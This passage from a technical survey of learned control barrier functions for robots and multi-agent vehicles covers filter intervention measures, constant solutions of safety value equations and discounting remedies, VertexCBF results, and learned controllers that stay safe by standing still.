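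One measure of this difference is the share of safe inputs that the filter changes. At p = 1 and v = −1, every input from −1 to 1 is safe for the next step, but the filter with γ = 1 passes only inputs of at least 0.5. It therefore changes 75% of the safe inputs. This number does not depend on the nominal controller, but calculating it requires the maximal safe set.

Most experiments instead record what the filter does along particular trajectories. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, use four measures. If w(t) is the correction that the filter adds to the nominal motion, they are:

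- intervention rate: the share of time steps at which |w| exceeds a small threshold
- total effort: the integral of |w| over time
- peak correction: the largest |w|
- path deviation: the integral over time of the distance between the filtered and nominal paths.

Vats and colleagues compared three filters on a nominal path that passes close to an obstacle without touching it, so every intervention was unnecessary. A filter that looks ahead along the whole nominal path never intervened, as its design guarantees for safe paths. A filter based only on the current distance to the obstacle intervened at 4.1% of the steps, and one that bends the direction of motion around the obstacle intervened at 27.8%.

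The distance filter intervened much less often than the bending method, but it changed the path more. Its path deviation was 0.692, against 0.365 for the bending method, and its peak correction was 0.552, against 0.492. The two methods used almost equal total effort. The comparison covers only one starting point and one obstacle, but it shows that a low intervention rate need not mean a small disturbance.

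A filter that is active more often can also make gentler corrections. Vats and colleagues had a robot arm lay down a standing plate near an obstacle, and no collisions occurred with either of the two filters they tested. The look-ahead filter was active 20.5% of the time and the distance filter 13.9%. The look-ahead filter started 0.86 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.12 seconds for the distance filter, and the arm traveled 21 centimeters along the obstacle's surface instead of 33.

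The nominal controller affects all of these numbers. If it brakes fully whenever the vehicle approaches the wall, even the filter with γ = 0 never intervenes, so its intervention rate, effort and path deviation are all zero. If the controller always accelerates toward the wall, even a perfect filter has to intervene. Comparisons between filters therefore need to use the same nominal controller, preferably one that approaches the constraint without always crossing it.

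A measure used by So and colleagues depends less on this choice. For each filter, they plot the states from which it keeps the system safe and, separately, the states where the nominal controller can influence its output. For a CBF filter they draw the edge of this second region at h = 0, but the region is smaller when γ = 0. The filter can then keep the vehicle safe from all 6.67 units, but the nominal controller can influence the output only in the 4 units with v ≥ 0, because the filter requires full braking everywhere else.

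The region of influence does not show how much influence the nominal controller has at each state. With γ = 0.01, the region includes the state p = 2, v = −1, where the nominal controller can only choose an input between 0.985 and 1.

### Measures of the task

Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023), in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, define three task measures for groups of vehicles or drones, which they call agents:

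- safety rate: the share of agents that never collide during the experiment
- goal-reaching rate: the share of agents that reach their goals by the end
- success rate: the share of agents that do both.

The success rate is the share of agents that both stay safe and reach their goals. Parked agents that are not touching have a safety rate of 100% and a success rate of 0%. Agents that ignore each other may all reach their goals, but those that collide on the way do not count as successes. The safety rate and the goal-reaching rate do not determine the success rate. If 95 of 100 agents stay safe and 80 reach their goals, anywhere from 75 to 80 may do both.

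Zhang and colleagues warn against measuring safety as the share of collision-free states. Their two-dimensional tests run for 2,500 time steps. If every agent spent 10 of those steps in a collision, 99.6% of the states would be collision-free, but the safety rate would be zero because every agent had collided.

A low success rate may mean that the filter is too cautious, the nominal controller is poor, the time limit is too short, or no safe route exists. Running the nominal controller without obstacles can show whether it could have finished in time.

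### The smallest useful set of measures

Coverage of the maximal safe set, the false-safe rate and the success rate can together reveal whether a certified set is empty or unsafe, and whether the certificate or its filter is too cautious. An empty set has zero coverage. Certified states from which the system fails raise the false-safe rate, provided the test runs the filter with nominal controllers that push toward danger. Excess caution lowers coverage if the set is too small, and the success rate if the filter brakes too early.

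All three measures are needed. Without coverage, a tiny certified set around the route of the test task would look perfect. Without the false-safe rate, a certificate for the whole constraint set would look perfect if the nominal controller happened to be careful. Without the success rate, the filter with γ = 0 and the correct braking formula would pass, although it never lets the vehicle drive toward the wall.

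If a verifier has proved the barrier condition, the proof can replace the false-safe rate, at least for the model it covers. Verification is also a stronger test, because it would have rejected the straight line h = p + v, which no simulation with full braking in the window could have rejected.

Coverage is harder to measure, because the maximal safe set is usually unknown in systems with many state variables. A practical substitute is to pool the simulations from all the methods under comparison and take every state from which at least one controller stayed safe. For the trunk, this pool would be about 10% of the box. The empty set would cover none of it, and VertexCBF's certified set would cover about 70%. The pool can miss safe states from which none of the controllers stayed safe, and it can include states from which the system would have failed after the simulation ended. But every certificate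 is compared with the same pool, so a bad controller can't improve its certificate's score.

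## Constant solutions when the certificate is trained as a value function

Penalties on violations do not favor a large certified set over a small one, so some researchers train the network to match the safety value function, whose certified set is the maximal safe set. But the equation they train on has other solutions, and the simplest of these usually certify no states.

### The safety value function

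Let c(x) be a safety margin that is at least 0 inside the constraint set and negative outside it, such as the distance p to the wall. The safety value of a state is the best worst-case margin that any allowed control can achieve from there:

V(x) = sup over controls of inf over times t ≥ 0 of c(x(t)).

The infimum is the lowest margin along a trajectory, and the supremum is the highest value of this lowest margin over all controls. For a vehicle approaching the wall, full braking is the best control, so the braking formula gives V. For example, V = 1.5 at p = 2 and v = −1.

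The states with V ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set. If some control keeps the system in the constraint set forever, the margin never drops below 0 along that trajectory, so V is at least 0. Conversely, if V is positive, some control keeps the margin above 0 forever. When V is exactly 0, we must also assume that some control attains the supremum.

Training requires a condition that a program can check at a single state. The stationary Hamilton–Jacobi equation provides one:

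min{ c(x) − V(x), max over allowed u of ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) } = 0.

Neither term may be negative, and at least one must be zero. The first term is never negative because the worst future margin cannot exceed the present one. The second is never negative because the best control can always keep V from falling. V therefore also satisfies the barrier condition at certified states. If V is below c, as when a vehicle is approaching the wall, the worst moment is still ahead, and even the best control can only hold V constant. If V equals c, as when the vehicle is moving away, the worst moment is now, and V may rise afterwards.

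The training loss squares the left side of the equation and averages it over sampled states.

### Constants satisfy the equation

A constant function V = a has zero gradient, so the second term is zero under any control. The equation then holds whenever a ≤ c(x) at every state in the domain. If the domain contains any violation, c is negative somewhere, so a must be negative too and the certified set is empty. For the wall with p from −1 to 2, the lowest margin is −1, so the constant −1 satisfies the equation exactly.

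Denser sampling cannot expose this constant because it has zero loss at every state, whereas the shifted Lyapunov function had zero loss only if the samples missed a small region. Sampling only inside the constraint set doesn't help either, because the constant 0 then has zero loss and certifies every sampled state, including those from which a crash is unavoidable.

Other solutions equal the true value function V at some states and are constant at the rest. For any number a, the function min(V(x), a) equals V where V is below a and equals a elsewhere, so it satisfies the equation wherever it has a gradient. With a = −0.1, it is correct at every state whose true value is below −0.1, but it certifies no states. A network can therefore learn varied and largely accurate values for the unsafe states and still have an empty certified set.

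The equation allows all this because it limits V only from above and otherwise restricts only how V changes, so it has no term that raises a low V.

### The same failure in discrete time

Reinforcement learning methods usually replace the gradient with a step to the next state x⁺. The safety value then satisfies the Bellman recursion

V(x) = min{ c(x), max over u of V(x⁺) }.

If V = a and a ≤ c(x) everywhere, the right side is min{c(x), a} = a, so the constant is again a solution. In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) use these constants to show that the recursion is not a contraction, since it leaves any two of them the same distance apart. A contraction is an update that brings any two functions closer together by at least a fixed factor. It has only one solution, and repeated updates converge to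 it from any starting point.

Grid-based solvers avoid the problem by starting from V = c. Each update can then only lower the values, and they converge to the true ones. A neural network lacks this protection because it usually starts from random weights and each gradient step changes its output at many states at once.

### How discounting removes the constants

The usual remedy gives extra weight to the present margin. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, state the version that Jaime Fisac and coauthors introduced in 2019. For the best control, and with positive margins meaning safe, it becomes

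V(x) = (1 − β)c(x) + β min{ c(x), max over u of V(x⁺) },

where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. One can read β as the probability that the episode continues after each step. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces a discount for the same reason, that the infinite-horizon recursion is not a contraction.

Substituting a constant a ≤ c(x) into the discounted recursion gives a = (1 − β)c(x) + βa, which simplifies to a = c(x). A constant can therefore solve the recursion only if the margin c(x) is the same at every state.

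The update is now also a contraction. If two guesses for V differ by at most D, their maxima over u also differ by at most D, and taking the minimum with c(x) cannot increase the difference. Multiplying by β then reduces it to at most βD. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves a similar result in continuous time for tasks that require reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Akametalu and colleagues checked this numerically on a double integrator, using their own form of discounting. Starting from zero everywhere instead of from the margin changed the final values by at most 0.0003.

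Discounting can move the value function away from a bad constant guess. For a parked vehicle with a margin of 1 and an initial guess of V = −1, the undiscounted update returns −1 forever. With β = 0.9, the guess rises to −0.8, then to −0.62, and after n updates it is 1 − 2βⁿ. It becomes positive at the seventh update, which certifies the parked state.

The discount also introduces an error. Suppose a vehicle has a margin of 1 for k steps and then a margin of −1 forever, whatever it does. Its true safety value is −1, but its discounted value is 1 − 2βᵏ. With β = 0.9, the discounted value is positive when the crash is seven or more steps away, so the certificate classifies the vehicle as safe even though it cannot avoid crashing.

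The two formulas are the same. With β = 0.99, the parked vehicle needs 69 updates, and the certificate misses crashes 69 or more steps away. With β = 0.999, both numbers are 693. A discount that removes constant solutions quickly therefore also makes the certificate miss crashes in the near future.

The error always makes the certified set too large, because the discounted recursion averages the worst margin with the present one, which is at least as high. Akametalu and colleagues derive a correction for their form of discounting. If L is the highest margin, ρ is the discount rate and the lowest margin occurs within time T, no unsafe state has a discounted value above L(1 − e^(−ρT)). Certifying only states above that threshold excludes all unsafe states, but also some safe ones. In their double integrator test, T was 2 and ρ was 0.1 or 0.2, so the thresholds were 18% and 33% of L.

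A discounted value can also violate the barrier condition. In the crash example, it falls from positive to negative as the crash approaches, so the vehicle leaves the certified set. In *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) find that the discounted equation has a unique solution, unlike the undiscounted one, but that its inequality no longer matches the barrier condition.

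Researchers therefore start training with a strong discount, which moves the network away from constants, and then relax it toward β = 1 to reduce the error. At β = 1 the constants are solutions again, so the method relies on the network being close to the true value by then. In the version that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline, β rose from 0.9 to 0.99. If training stops at 0.99, a certificate in the crash example still misses anything 69 steps away.

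### Alternatives to a one-step discount

Chen and colleagues separate the two effects of the discount. Their method evaluates a fixed controller by following a recorded trajectory for a random number of steps n and taking the lowest margin along the way. It includes the network's own estimate at the last step only with probability δⁿ, where δ < 1. Otherwise the target consists only of observed margins, so a constant cannot match it. The update is a contraction for any δ < 1, while a different parameter, λ, sets the average n to 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, although in practice the length of the recordings limits it. Raising λ makes the values more accurate, and the update remains a contraction. In tests on a humanoid robot, the method estimated both safe-set boundaries and margins better than one-step learning did.

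Another option is to limit the time horizon. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backward from a final time, at which the value must equal the margin. A constant does not satisfy that condition, so the method needs no discount, but its values describe safety only up to the final time.

Choi and colleagues instead start from a set of initial states and use an equation whose solution is unique and satisfies the barrier condition almost everywhere. Their certificate covers an invariant region that contains the initial states, so the region cannot be empty. However, the equation describes the smallest such region, not the maximal safe set.

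### Policy neural CBFs

In 2023, So and colleagues avoided the search for the best control altogether. They fixed a controller, or policy, π and trained a network on the worst margin that this policy would encounter:

V^π(x) = inf over t ≥ 0 of c(x(t)), with π choosing every input.

The exact V^π is a valid CBF for any policy π. It never exceeds c, so it is negative at unsafe states. It also never decreases along a trajectory of π, because the minimum over the rest of a trajectory cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole. π's input therefore satisfies the barrier condition at every certified state.

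The training data consist of segments of simulated trajectories, each recorded as its first state, its last state and the lowest margin in between. The network is trained so that its value at the first state matches the lower of that margin and its value at the last state. A low constant also satisfies this recursion. To rule it out, So and colleagues add a discount and gradually reduce it to zero during training.

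The certified set contains exactly the states from which π stays safe. Vats and colleagues prove a version of this for robot motion plans, showing that every obstacle-free set that is forward invariant under the plan lies inside the certified set. This holds because every trajectory that starts in such a set stays in it and so never hits an obstacle.

A poor policy therefore gives a small certified set even if training is perfect. In the wall example, a policy that brakes fully whenever the vehicle approaches certifies all 6.67 safe units. With half braking, the stopping distance is v² and the set shrinks to 5.89 units. A policy that coasts certifies only the 4 units with v ≥ 0. If the policy always accelerates toward the wall, every trajectory crashes, so the correct V^π certifies nothing and is a vacuous certificate.

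To depend less on the first policy, So and colleagues use V^π in a safety filter, treat the filtered controller as a new policy, learn its value and repeat. The new controller can use inputs that the old one never chose. They prove that the exact filter keeps the system safe from at least as many states as π did, but not that this set of states must grow.

In experiments by So and colleagues, the safe set did grow. On a double integrator with positions limited to |p| ≤ 1, it covered nearly the whole maximal safe set after two rounds. In a simulation, two quadcopters had to stay within communication range of each other and avoid a moving obstacle that was faster than they were. Under the first policy, they flew in circles regardless of the constraints. Two rounds reduced the share of starting states that led to a violation to near zero, 90% below the next best method. The team then repeated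 the scenario with two real drones and a walking robot as the obstacle.

The largest system was the F-16 model, which has 16 state variables and three inputs and had to stay within an altitude range. The filter kept it safe from a much larger region of starting states than the competing filters did. That comparison shows one two-dimensional slice of the state space, so it is weak evidence about coverage in the other 14 dimensions. A learned V^π also carries no safety guarantee until someone verifies it, as So and colleagues stress.

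### Training on the equation directly

Policy neural CBFs need simulated trajectories. Manda, Chen and Fazlyab (2024), in *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation*, trained on a Hamilton–Jacobi equation at sampled states instead. They wrote the certificate in residual form,

h(x) = c(x) − r(x),

where the network outputs r(x) ≥ 0. Since h can never exceed c, the certified set always lies inside the constraint set.

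They compared the equation loss with the penalty on violations of the barrier condition, using the same network form for both. On a double integrator with obstacles, the penalty alone gave a certified set with zero volume, while the equation loss certified 57% of the constraint set. On an aircraft model with seven state variables, the penalty alone certified 0.0008% and the equation loss 71%. However, the larger sets were less reliable. On the double integrator, the average violation of the barrier condition was about 200 times as large with the equation loss as with the penalty alone.

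Their equation adds a term γh to the derivative, so negative constants no longer satisfy it. Inside the constraint set, a constant a < 0 has a loss of γ²a². With γ = 1 and a = −0.01, the loss is only 0.0001, so a certificate with an empty safe set can still have a near-zero loss. The constant 0 has exactly zero loss because Manda and colleagues sample only inside the constraint set. Choi and colleagues also note that the equation with this term can have several solutions, and that its value function may be unbounded or discontinuous.

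### VertexCBF

Derajić and colleagues' VertexCBF keeps the residual form but adds labels, which are estimates of the true safety value at selected states. A constant solution cannot match all of these labels if they differ between states.

To compute a label, a program searches for the control sequence whose worst margin over a limited time is highest. It tries only extreme controls, such as full braking and full acceleration. The term ∇V·(f + gu) is linear in u, so if the allowed inputs form a polytope, such as a box, it is largest at a corner. With M corners and K time steps, there are still M^K sequences, which is about a million for the inverted pendulum with two corners and 20 steps. For larger cases, a beam search extends many sequences at once and keeps only the best few hundred or thousand after each step.

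The total loss is

w × (equation loss) + (1 − w) × (mean squared error on the labels),

with a weight w between 0 and 1. For the pendulum, Derajić and colleagues used labels at 3,600 states, equation samples at 10,000 states and w = 0.2.

The quadruped trunk was one of 15 test systems, which have between 2 and 13 state variables. Derajić and colleagues compared the same three kinds of training on each, with five runs per kind. The search over all controls samples random sequences, and only the labels differed between the methods. For six of the systems, the table gives the average effective safe volume, followed by the false-safe rate:

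| System (state variables) | Equation only | Labels from all controls | VertexCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 0.00; 100% | 0.08; 0.00% | 0.22; 0.00% |
| Double integrator (2) | 0.41; 0.00% | 0.39; 0.00% | 0.41; 0.00% |
| Vertical drone (2) | 0.35; 36.80% | 0.00; all sets empty | 0.58; 0.00% |
| Cart-pole (4) | 0.06; 88.14% | 0.00; all sets empty | 0.32; 0.16% |
| Landing rocket (7) | 0.09; 76.45% | 0.02; 56.41% | 0.24; 1.17% |
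| Quadrotor (13) | 0.88; 5.75% | 0.91; 1.21% | 0.91; 1.07% |

On the pendulum, equation-only training ended with an empty certified set in four of five runs. The fifth run certified some states, but the pendulum left the constraint set from every one of them. The average intersection over union with the maximal safe set was 1.54%, compared with 96% for VertexCBF. Since the four empty runs contribute zero, the fifth must have scored about 7.7%, so some of the states it certified were safe in principle. The controller derived from its h was evidently too poor to keep the pendulum in the constraint set even from those states.

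Equation-only training failed differently on the cart-pole, where it certified too many states as safe instead of none. An effective safe volume of 0.06 and a false-safe rate of 88% imply that the certified sets filled roughly half of the box, more than VertexCBF's 0.32.

On the double integrator, training with the equation alone gave an intersection over union of 98.4%, marginally above VertexCBF's 98.1%. Training therefore does not always find a constant solution when one exists, but success on one simple system does not show that the method will work on others.

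The baseline follows the approach of Manda and colleagues, but the equation Derajić and colleagues give for it lacks the γh term and so allows negative constants. These results therefore do not show that the loss of Manda and colleagues would fail in the same way.

### What keeps the network away from constants

The equation-only method depends heavily on the residual form. In an ablation, Derajić and colleagues replaced r(x) with a network that outputs V directly, and equation-only training produced an empty set in every run on 14 of the 15 systems, including the double integrator. On the remaining system, a robot arm, the false-safe rate was 40%. A network that outputs V directly can represent a constant V by outputting a constant, whereas a network in residual form has to reproduce the whole shape of c(x).

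The residual form matters less when training uses labels. VertexCBF still found nonempty sets on all 15 systems without the residual form, but the false-safe rate rose on 13 of them. On the cart-pole, it rose from 0.16% to 20%.

A second test varied the weight w on the pendulum, with three runs per value. For w between 0 and 0.5, the effective safe volume stayed between 0.20 and 0.22. At 0.7, every certified set was empty. At 0.9 and 1, the sets were nonempty, but every certified state failed. At w = 1 the method is identical to the equation-only baseline, which had mostly produced empty sets. The random initialization may therefore determine which useless solution appears.

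The flat range includes w = 0, where the equation has no effect. Derajić and colleagues set w to 0 for the cart-pole, the robot arm, the quadruped trunk and an underwater vehicle. VertexCBF's success on those systems therefore comes from the labels and the residual form alone, so it supports using good labels but is not evidence for combining them with the equation.

Poor labels can also make the certified set empty. From 160 random starting states of the pendulum, the search over all controls found safe trajectories in only a few cases, while the search over extreme controls found one from every state in the maximal safe set. When a search finds no safe trajectory from a safe state, it labels that state unsafe, and the network learns the error. This explains how the search over all controls could lead to empty sets on the vertical drone and the cart-pole, even though labels rule out most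 constant solutions.

### Label errors and missing guarantees

VertexCBF's labels can be too low or too high. A beam search may discard the best sequence, which lowers the label and shrinks the certified set. A short horizon raises the label and enlarges the set because it misses later violations. For example, at p = 1 and v = −2 the vehicle needs 2 units of distance to stop. After half a time unit of full braking it has traveled only 0.875, so a search that ends there gives a margin of 0.125 and labels the state safe, although the true value is −1.

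With a fixed number of steps, a longer time step extends the horizon but makes the simulation less accurate. Derajić and colleagues varied the time step on the underwater vehicle, using 40 steps throughout. Steps of 0.02 seconds gave a horizon of only 0.8 seconds, shorter than the vehicle's braking time, and a false-safe rate of 3.9%. With steps of 0.4 seconds, the simulation became inaccurate and the false-unsafe rate rose to 7.0%. Steps between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds gave false-safe rates of at most 1.2%.

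Better labels also take time to compute. They took one second for the pendulum but more than three hours for the underwater vehicle, because the box of allowed values for its six inputs has 64 corners. Derajić and colleagues expect that the method may require too much computation for a full humanoid model.

VertexCBF has no proof that training converges and no bound on the error of the learned V. The evidence for safety comes from simulations lasting a few seconds, and about 1% of certified states failed on the underwater vehicle. Derajić and colleagues also tested a filter on a mobile robot while one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed its path. The robot avoided a collision in all ten trials, although h became slightly negative at times. Ten collision-free trials are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26% (95% confidence).

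## Certificates that hold because the controller stops the system

A certificate can cover every safe state and pass verification while the system it protects never moves. This can happen when training adjusts the controller together with the certificate, because standing still is an easy way to satisfy the barrier condition.

### Why standing still satisfies the condition

Suppose that at every state in the constraint set, some allowed input u_stop holds the system still, so that f(x) + g(x)u_stop = 0. At every state with h ≥ 0, this input gives

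dh/dt = ∇h(x)·0 = 0 ≥ −α(h(x)).

The gradient of h drops out, so any h that is negative outside the constraint set is a valid CBF, whether it certifies a single point or the whole constraint set.

Suppose a vehicle at the wall has a controller that sets its velocity directly, so that dp/dt = u with |u| ≤ 1. The input u = 0 holds the vehicle still anywhere, and h = p certifies every state with p ≥ 0. This certificate is correct because the vehicle can stay safe from all of those states. Its coverage is 100% and its false-safe rate is 0%, whether the vehicle drives around or never moves. Distinguishing these two cases requires a measure of task performance, such as the success rate.

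A vehicle that controls its acceleration can stand still only once its velocity is zero, so its certificate has to leave room for braking. Some vehicles cannot stop at all. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), Choi, Aloor and colleagues simulate air taxis with a minimum speed of about 30 meters per second. At that speed and the maximum turn rate of 0.1 radians per second, an air taxi flies a circle with a radius of 300 meters. If h is the smallest safety margin anywhere on the circle, h stays constant as the aircraft goes round, so dh/dt is again zero. Circling can therefore replace standing still, but only where a circle 600 meters across is free.

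A loss that also covers uncertified states gives some protection against controllers that stop the system, because it requires h to rise in those states, and h cannot rise while the system is stationary. But a controller can still satisfy this loss by moving the system out of the uncertified states and stopping it as soon as h reaches 0.

### Stopping as a fallback and as deployed behavior

The barrier condition has to hold for only one allowed input. Stopping can be that input, and a safety filter can still let the system move. With h = p and γ = 1, the filter for the velocity-controlled vehicle allows any u ≥ −p. The vehicle may therefore drive toward the wall at full speed when p = 2 and at up to half speed when p = 0.5. Similarly, the braking formula relies on full braking to show that a safe input exists, but a filter can still allow other inputs.

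In joint training, the loss uses dh/dt computed from the controller network's output, so that particular output must satisfy the condition. A controller that always stops the system satisfies it at every certified state, and the safety terms do not favor any other controller.

GCBF, the graph-based method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, illustrates the problem. Each agent has its own value of h, which a network computes from nearby agents and obstacles, and all agents share one learned controller. Three safety terms in the loss require h ≥ 0.02 at samples labeled safe, h ≤ −0.02 at samples labeled unsafe, and dh/dt + h ≥ 0.02 at the safe samples. If all agents stand still and h equals 0.02 at every safe sample and −0.02 at every unsafe one, all three terms are exactly zero. h can also change smoothly between the two values, because the labels leave a gap between safe and unsafe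 distances.

A fourth term penalizes the difference between the learned controller's action and the nominal controller's. It is the only term that penalizes agents for staying parked. During training, GCBF gradually shifts from data generated by the nominal controller to data generated by the learned one. This could make the problem worse, because a controller that had started to park agents would then train mostly on parked agents.

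### A filter that forbids all motion toward the wall

A certificate can also enforce inactivity through its filter. For the vehicle that controls its acceleration, the straight-line candidate h = v + kp has the derivative dh/dt = u + kv. On the edge of the certified set, v = −kp, so

dh/dt = u − k²p.

Even full braking, u = 1, keeps this at or above zero only if k²p ≤ 1. The condition fails beyond p = 1 when k = 1, and beyond p = 100 when k = 0.1, so only k = 0 is valid on an endless track.

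A designer who needs the certificate only up to p = 2 could choose k = 0.7, which certifies 5.4 of the 6.67 safe units in the window. But the guarantee would no longer hold if the vehicle drove past p = 2 and came back too fast.

With k = 0, the certificate is h = v and the filter requires u ≥ −γv. Suppose the vehicle is at rest at p = 2, its goal is at p = 1, and the nominal controller proposes u = −1. The filter changes this to 0, and the vehicle stays at p = 2 forever. If the vehicle instead starts at p = 2 moving away from the wall at a speed of 1, with γ = 1, the filter lets it brake but not turn around. Its speed decays exponentially and it approaches p = 3, farther from its goal.

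Since this certificate covers only 4 of the 6.67 safe units, coverage gives some warning here, whereas it gave none for the velocity-controlled vehicle.

### Safe agents that never arrive

Experiments with many agents often report safety and goal-reaching separately. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used simulated cars that steer and accelerate to compare GCBF with MDCBF, an earlier method that learns a barrier function for each pair of agents. MDCBF was about as safe as GCBF or safer, but fewer of its agents reached their goals.

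Both methods were tested in the same crowds, so crowding alone does not explain the difference. GCBF uses the nominal controller whenever that controller's action satisfies the barrier condition, while MDCBF always uses the learned controller. MDCBF also does not distinguish cooperating agents from obstacles, which Zhang and colleagues say can make it too cautious. This suggests that the difference comes from caution the MDCBF controller learned, although we cannot tell from reaching rates alone whether the agents stood still or took long detours.

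Crowding explains another of their results better than the possibility that the controller learned to stand still. With 128 agents and 32 obstacles, GCBF's success rate fell to 84%, while its safety rate never dropped below 99.12%. In tests without obstacles that kept density and travel distance constant as the number of agents grew, at least 97.1% of agents succeeded. A controller that had learned to stand still would have failed these tests too.

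Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) tested GCBF+, an improved version of the method, with 8 to 1,024 agents in an area of fixed size. GCBF+ had the best safety rate in the densest tests, but a smaller share of its agents reached their goals as the density rose. With InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards reaching the goal, the share stayed near 100%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the decline under GCBF+ comes from deadlocks, in which agents block each other and the nominal controller cannot free them.

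The simulation let agents keep moving after a collision, so they could reach their goals by driving through each other, and InforMARL's safety rate fell sharply. InforMARL's result therefore does not prove that safe routes existed.

A smaller test shows that safe routes can exist where a filtered controller gets stuck. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) placed four agents and four obstacles in a square two meters wide, and reported only three illustrative cases. With the GCBF+ certificate in a safety filter, an agent deadlocked in two cases and another hit an obstacle in the third. A policy trained on a longer horizon brought every agent safely to its goal in all three.

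Tests with a single agent remove crowding by other agents altogether. Chauhan and Garg (2026), in *BarrierFormer*, ran such tests among obstacles, with 32 environments and three training runs per method. One of the methods was CoBL-Diffusion, which generates a trajectory in many small steps and uses predefined barrier functions to steer it away from obstacles. The others included ConBaT, a transformer with a learned barrier function, and model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimizes a short plan. On a simulated Crazyflie drone, the results were:

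| Method | Safety rate | Reaching rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBL-Diffusion | 98.96% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| BarrierFormer | 94.79% | 94.79% | 89.58% |
| MPC | 93.75% | 100.00% | 93.75% |
| ConBaT | 91.7% | 96.9% | 88.5% |

In Chauhan and Garg's drone tests, CoBL-Diffusion had the best safety rate but never reached a goal. The other methods usually did, so the environments were not the cause. Chauhan and Garg attribute the failure to local traps, where steering away from obstacles prevents progress toward the goal. If they are right, the inactivity comes from how the planner uses barrier functions when it runs, and training need not have favored it. They also had to adapt CoBL-Diffusion to the drone, because its original tests used a simpler system.

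A low reaching rate does not always mean that the controller stopped the system. On a simulated car, CoBL-Diffusion reached only 2.08% of its goals, but its safety rate was also low, at 70.83%. The collisions show that the car was moving in many of the runs.

A robot's speed is more direct evidence of inactivity. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) searched for situations in which trained navigation policies behave badly, and found some where the robot barely moved. In several of these, no obstacle was visible, so crowding can't explain the lack of movement. The paper attributes it to poor local decisions by the policies. Because the policies had mostly reached their goals in training, these cases show learned inactivity in some situations but don't show that the objective rewarded it everywhere.

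An overly strict barrier condition can cause inactivity as well. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, by Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), introduces a method called DGPPO, which requires

h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − a)h(x)

from one time step to the next. With a = 0, h may never fall, and the trained agents were conservative and did poorly at their task. With a = 1.2, they were unsafe, because the condition lets h become negative in a single step. The values tested between 0 and 1 made little difference.

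In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GCBF+ also performed similarly for values of γ from 0.1 to 10, but its reaching rate fell at 0.01 and its safety rate fell at 100. This kind of inactivity is therefore easy to avoid, at least on the systems they tested.

### Keeping the controller near a nominal one

The simplest repair, used in GCBF, is to add a penalty η‖π(x) − u_nom(x)‖ on the difference between the learned and nominal actions. This penalty conflicts with safety wherever the nominal action is unsafe, so GCBF+ replaces u_nom with the action that a safety filter based on the current certificate h would choose.

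The velocity-controlled vehicle shows the difference. At p = 0.5 with γ = 1, the nominal controller proposes u = −1, but the barrier condition requires u ≥ −0.5. The loss at this state is the violation of the condition plus η times the distance from the target action:

| Learned action | Nominal target, η = 0.01 | Nominal target, η = 2 | Filtered target, any η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still, u = 0 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.5η |
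| Filtered action, u = −0.5 | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Nominal action, u = −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5η |

With a nominal target and a small weight, the best action's loss is only 0.005 lower than that of standing still, so training may barely distinguish them. With the same target and a large weight, the unsafe action has the lowest loss. With a filtered target, the best action has zero loss for every η, and the designer can raise the weight without rewarding unsafe behavior.

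Zhang and colleagues observed this pattern with one agent and one obstacle. With the nominal target, a small weight made the agent overly cautious, a large weight made it unsafe, and only a weight in between worked well. With the filtered target, the agent behaved well without careful tuning. No other agents were present, so the caution must have come from training.

BarrierFormer learns from filtered targets computed over a six-step horizon. During training, an optimizer finds the smallest corrections to the nominal actions needed to satisfy the barrier condition at every step, and the network learns to reproduce the first correction. On a double integrator, Chauhan and Garg measured a safety rate of 100% and a reaching rate of 97.92%. The methods in their comparison differ in many other ways, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of the targets.

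The quality of a filtered target depends on the certificate h. If h certifies unsafe states, the target may be unsafe. The target can also be unsafe when no allowed action satisfies the certificate condition, because GCBF+ then relaxes the condition at a high penalty. If h is too restrictive, the target may be to stand still. For example, with h = v, the filtered action for a parked vehicle whose goal lies toward the wall is u = 0, so a controller that never moves the vehicle matches the target exactly.

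Even a good certificate can produce training targets that stop the system. Suppose a velocity-controlled robot has a round obstacle directly between it and its goal, and the nominal controller drives straight ahead. The filter limits the speed toward the obstacle to γh, where h is the distance to its surface. The allowed action closest to the nominal one is to keep going straight but more slowly, so the robot slows down as it approaches and never goes around. A small sideways push would free it from a round obstacle, but a hollow in the obstacle could trap it from many starting points. The loss is zero throughout, because each action is the closest safe one to the nominal action.

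### Rewarding or requiring arrival

Training can instead reward progress directly, which lets the controller learn detours that the nominal controller would never produce. However, it is hard to decide how much weight to give progress relative to safety. Suppose the controller earns 10 points for reaching the goal, even if it collides on the way, and loses 100 points for a collision. Standing still scores 0, so driving scores better on average only if the probability of a collision is below 10%. An untrained controller that collides half the time averages −40 points. Once it has learned to stand still, it gains little experience of driving safely. If the penalty for a collision is only 5 points, driving scores better than standing still even when a collision is certain.

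On a double integrator, Zhang and colleagues found that InforMARL performed well only when the collision weight was between about 1 and 10. Smaller weights led to collisions, and larger ones kept agents from reaching their goals.

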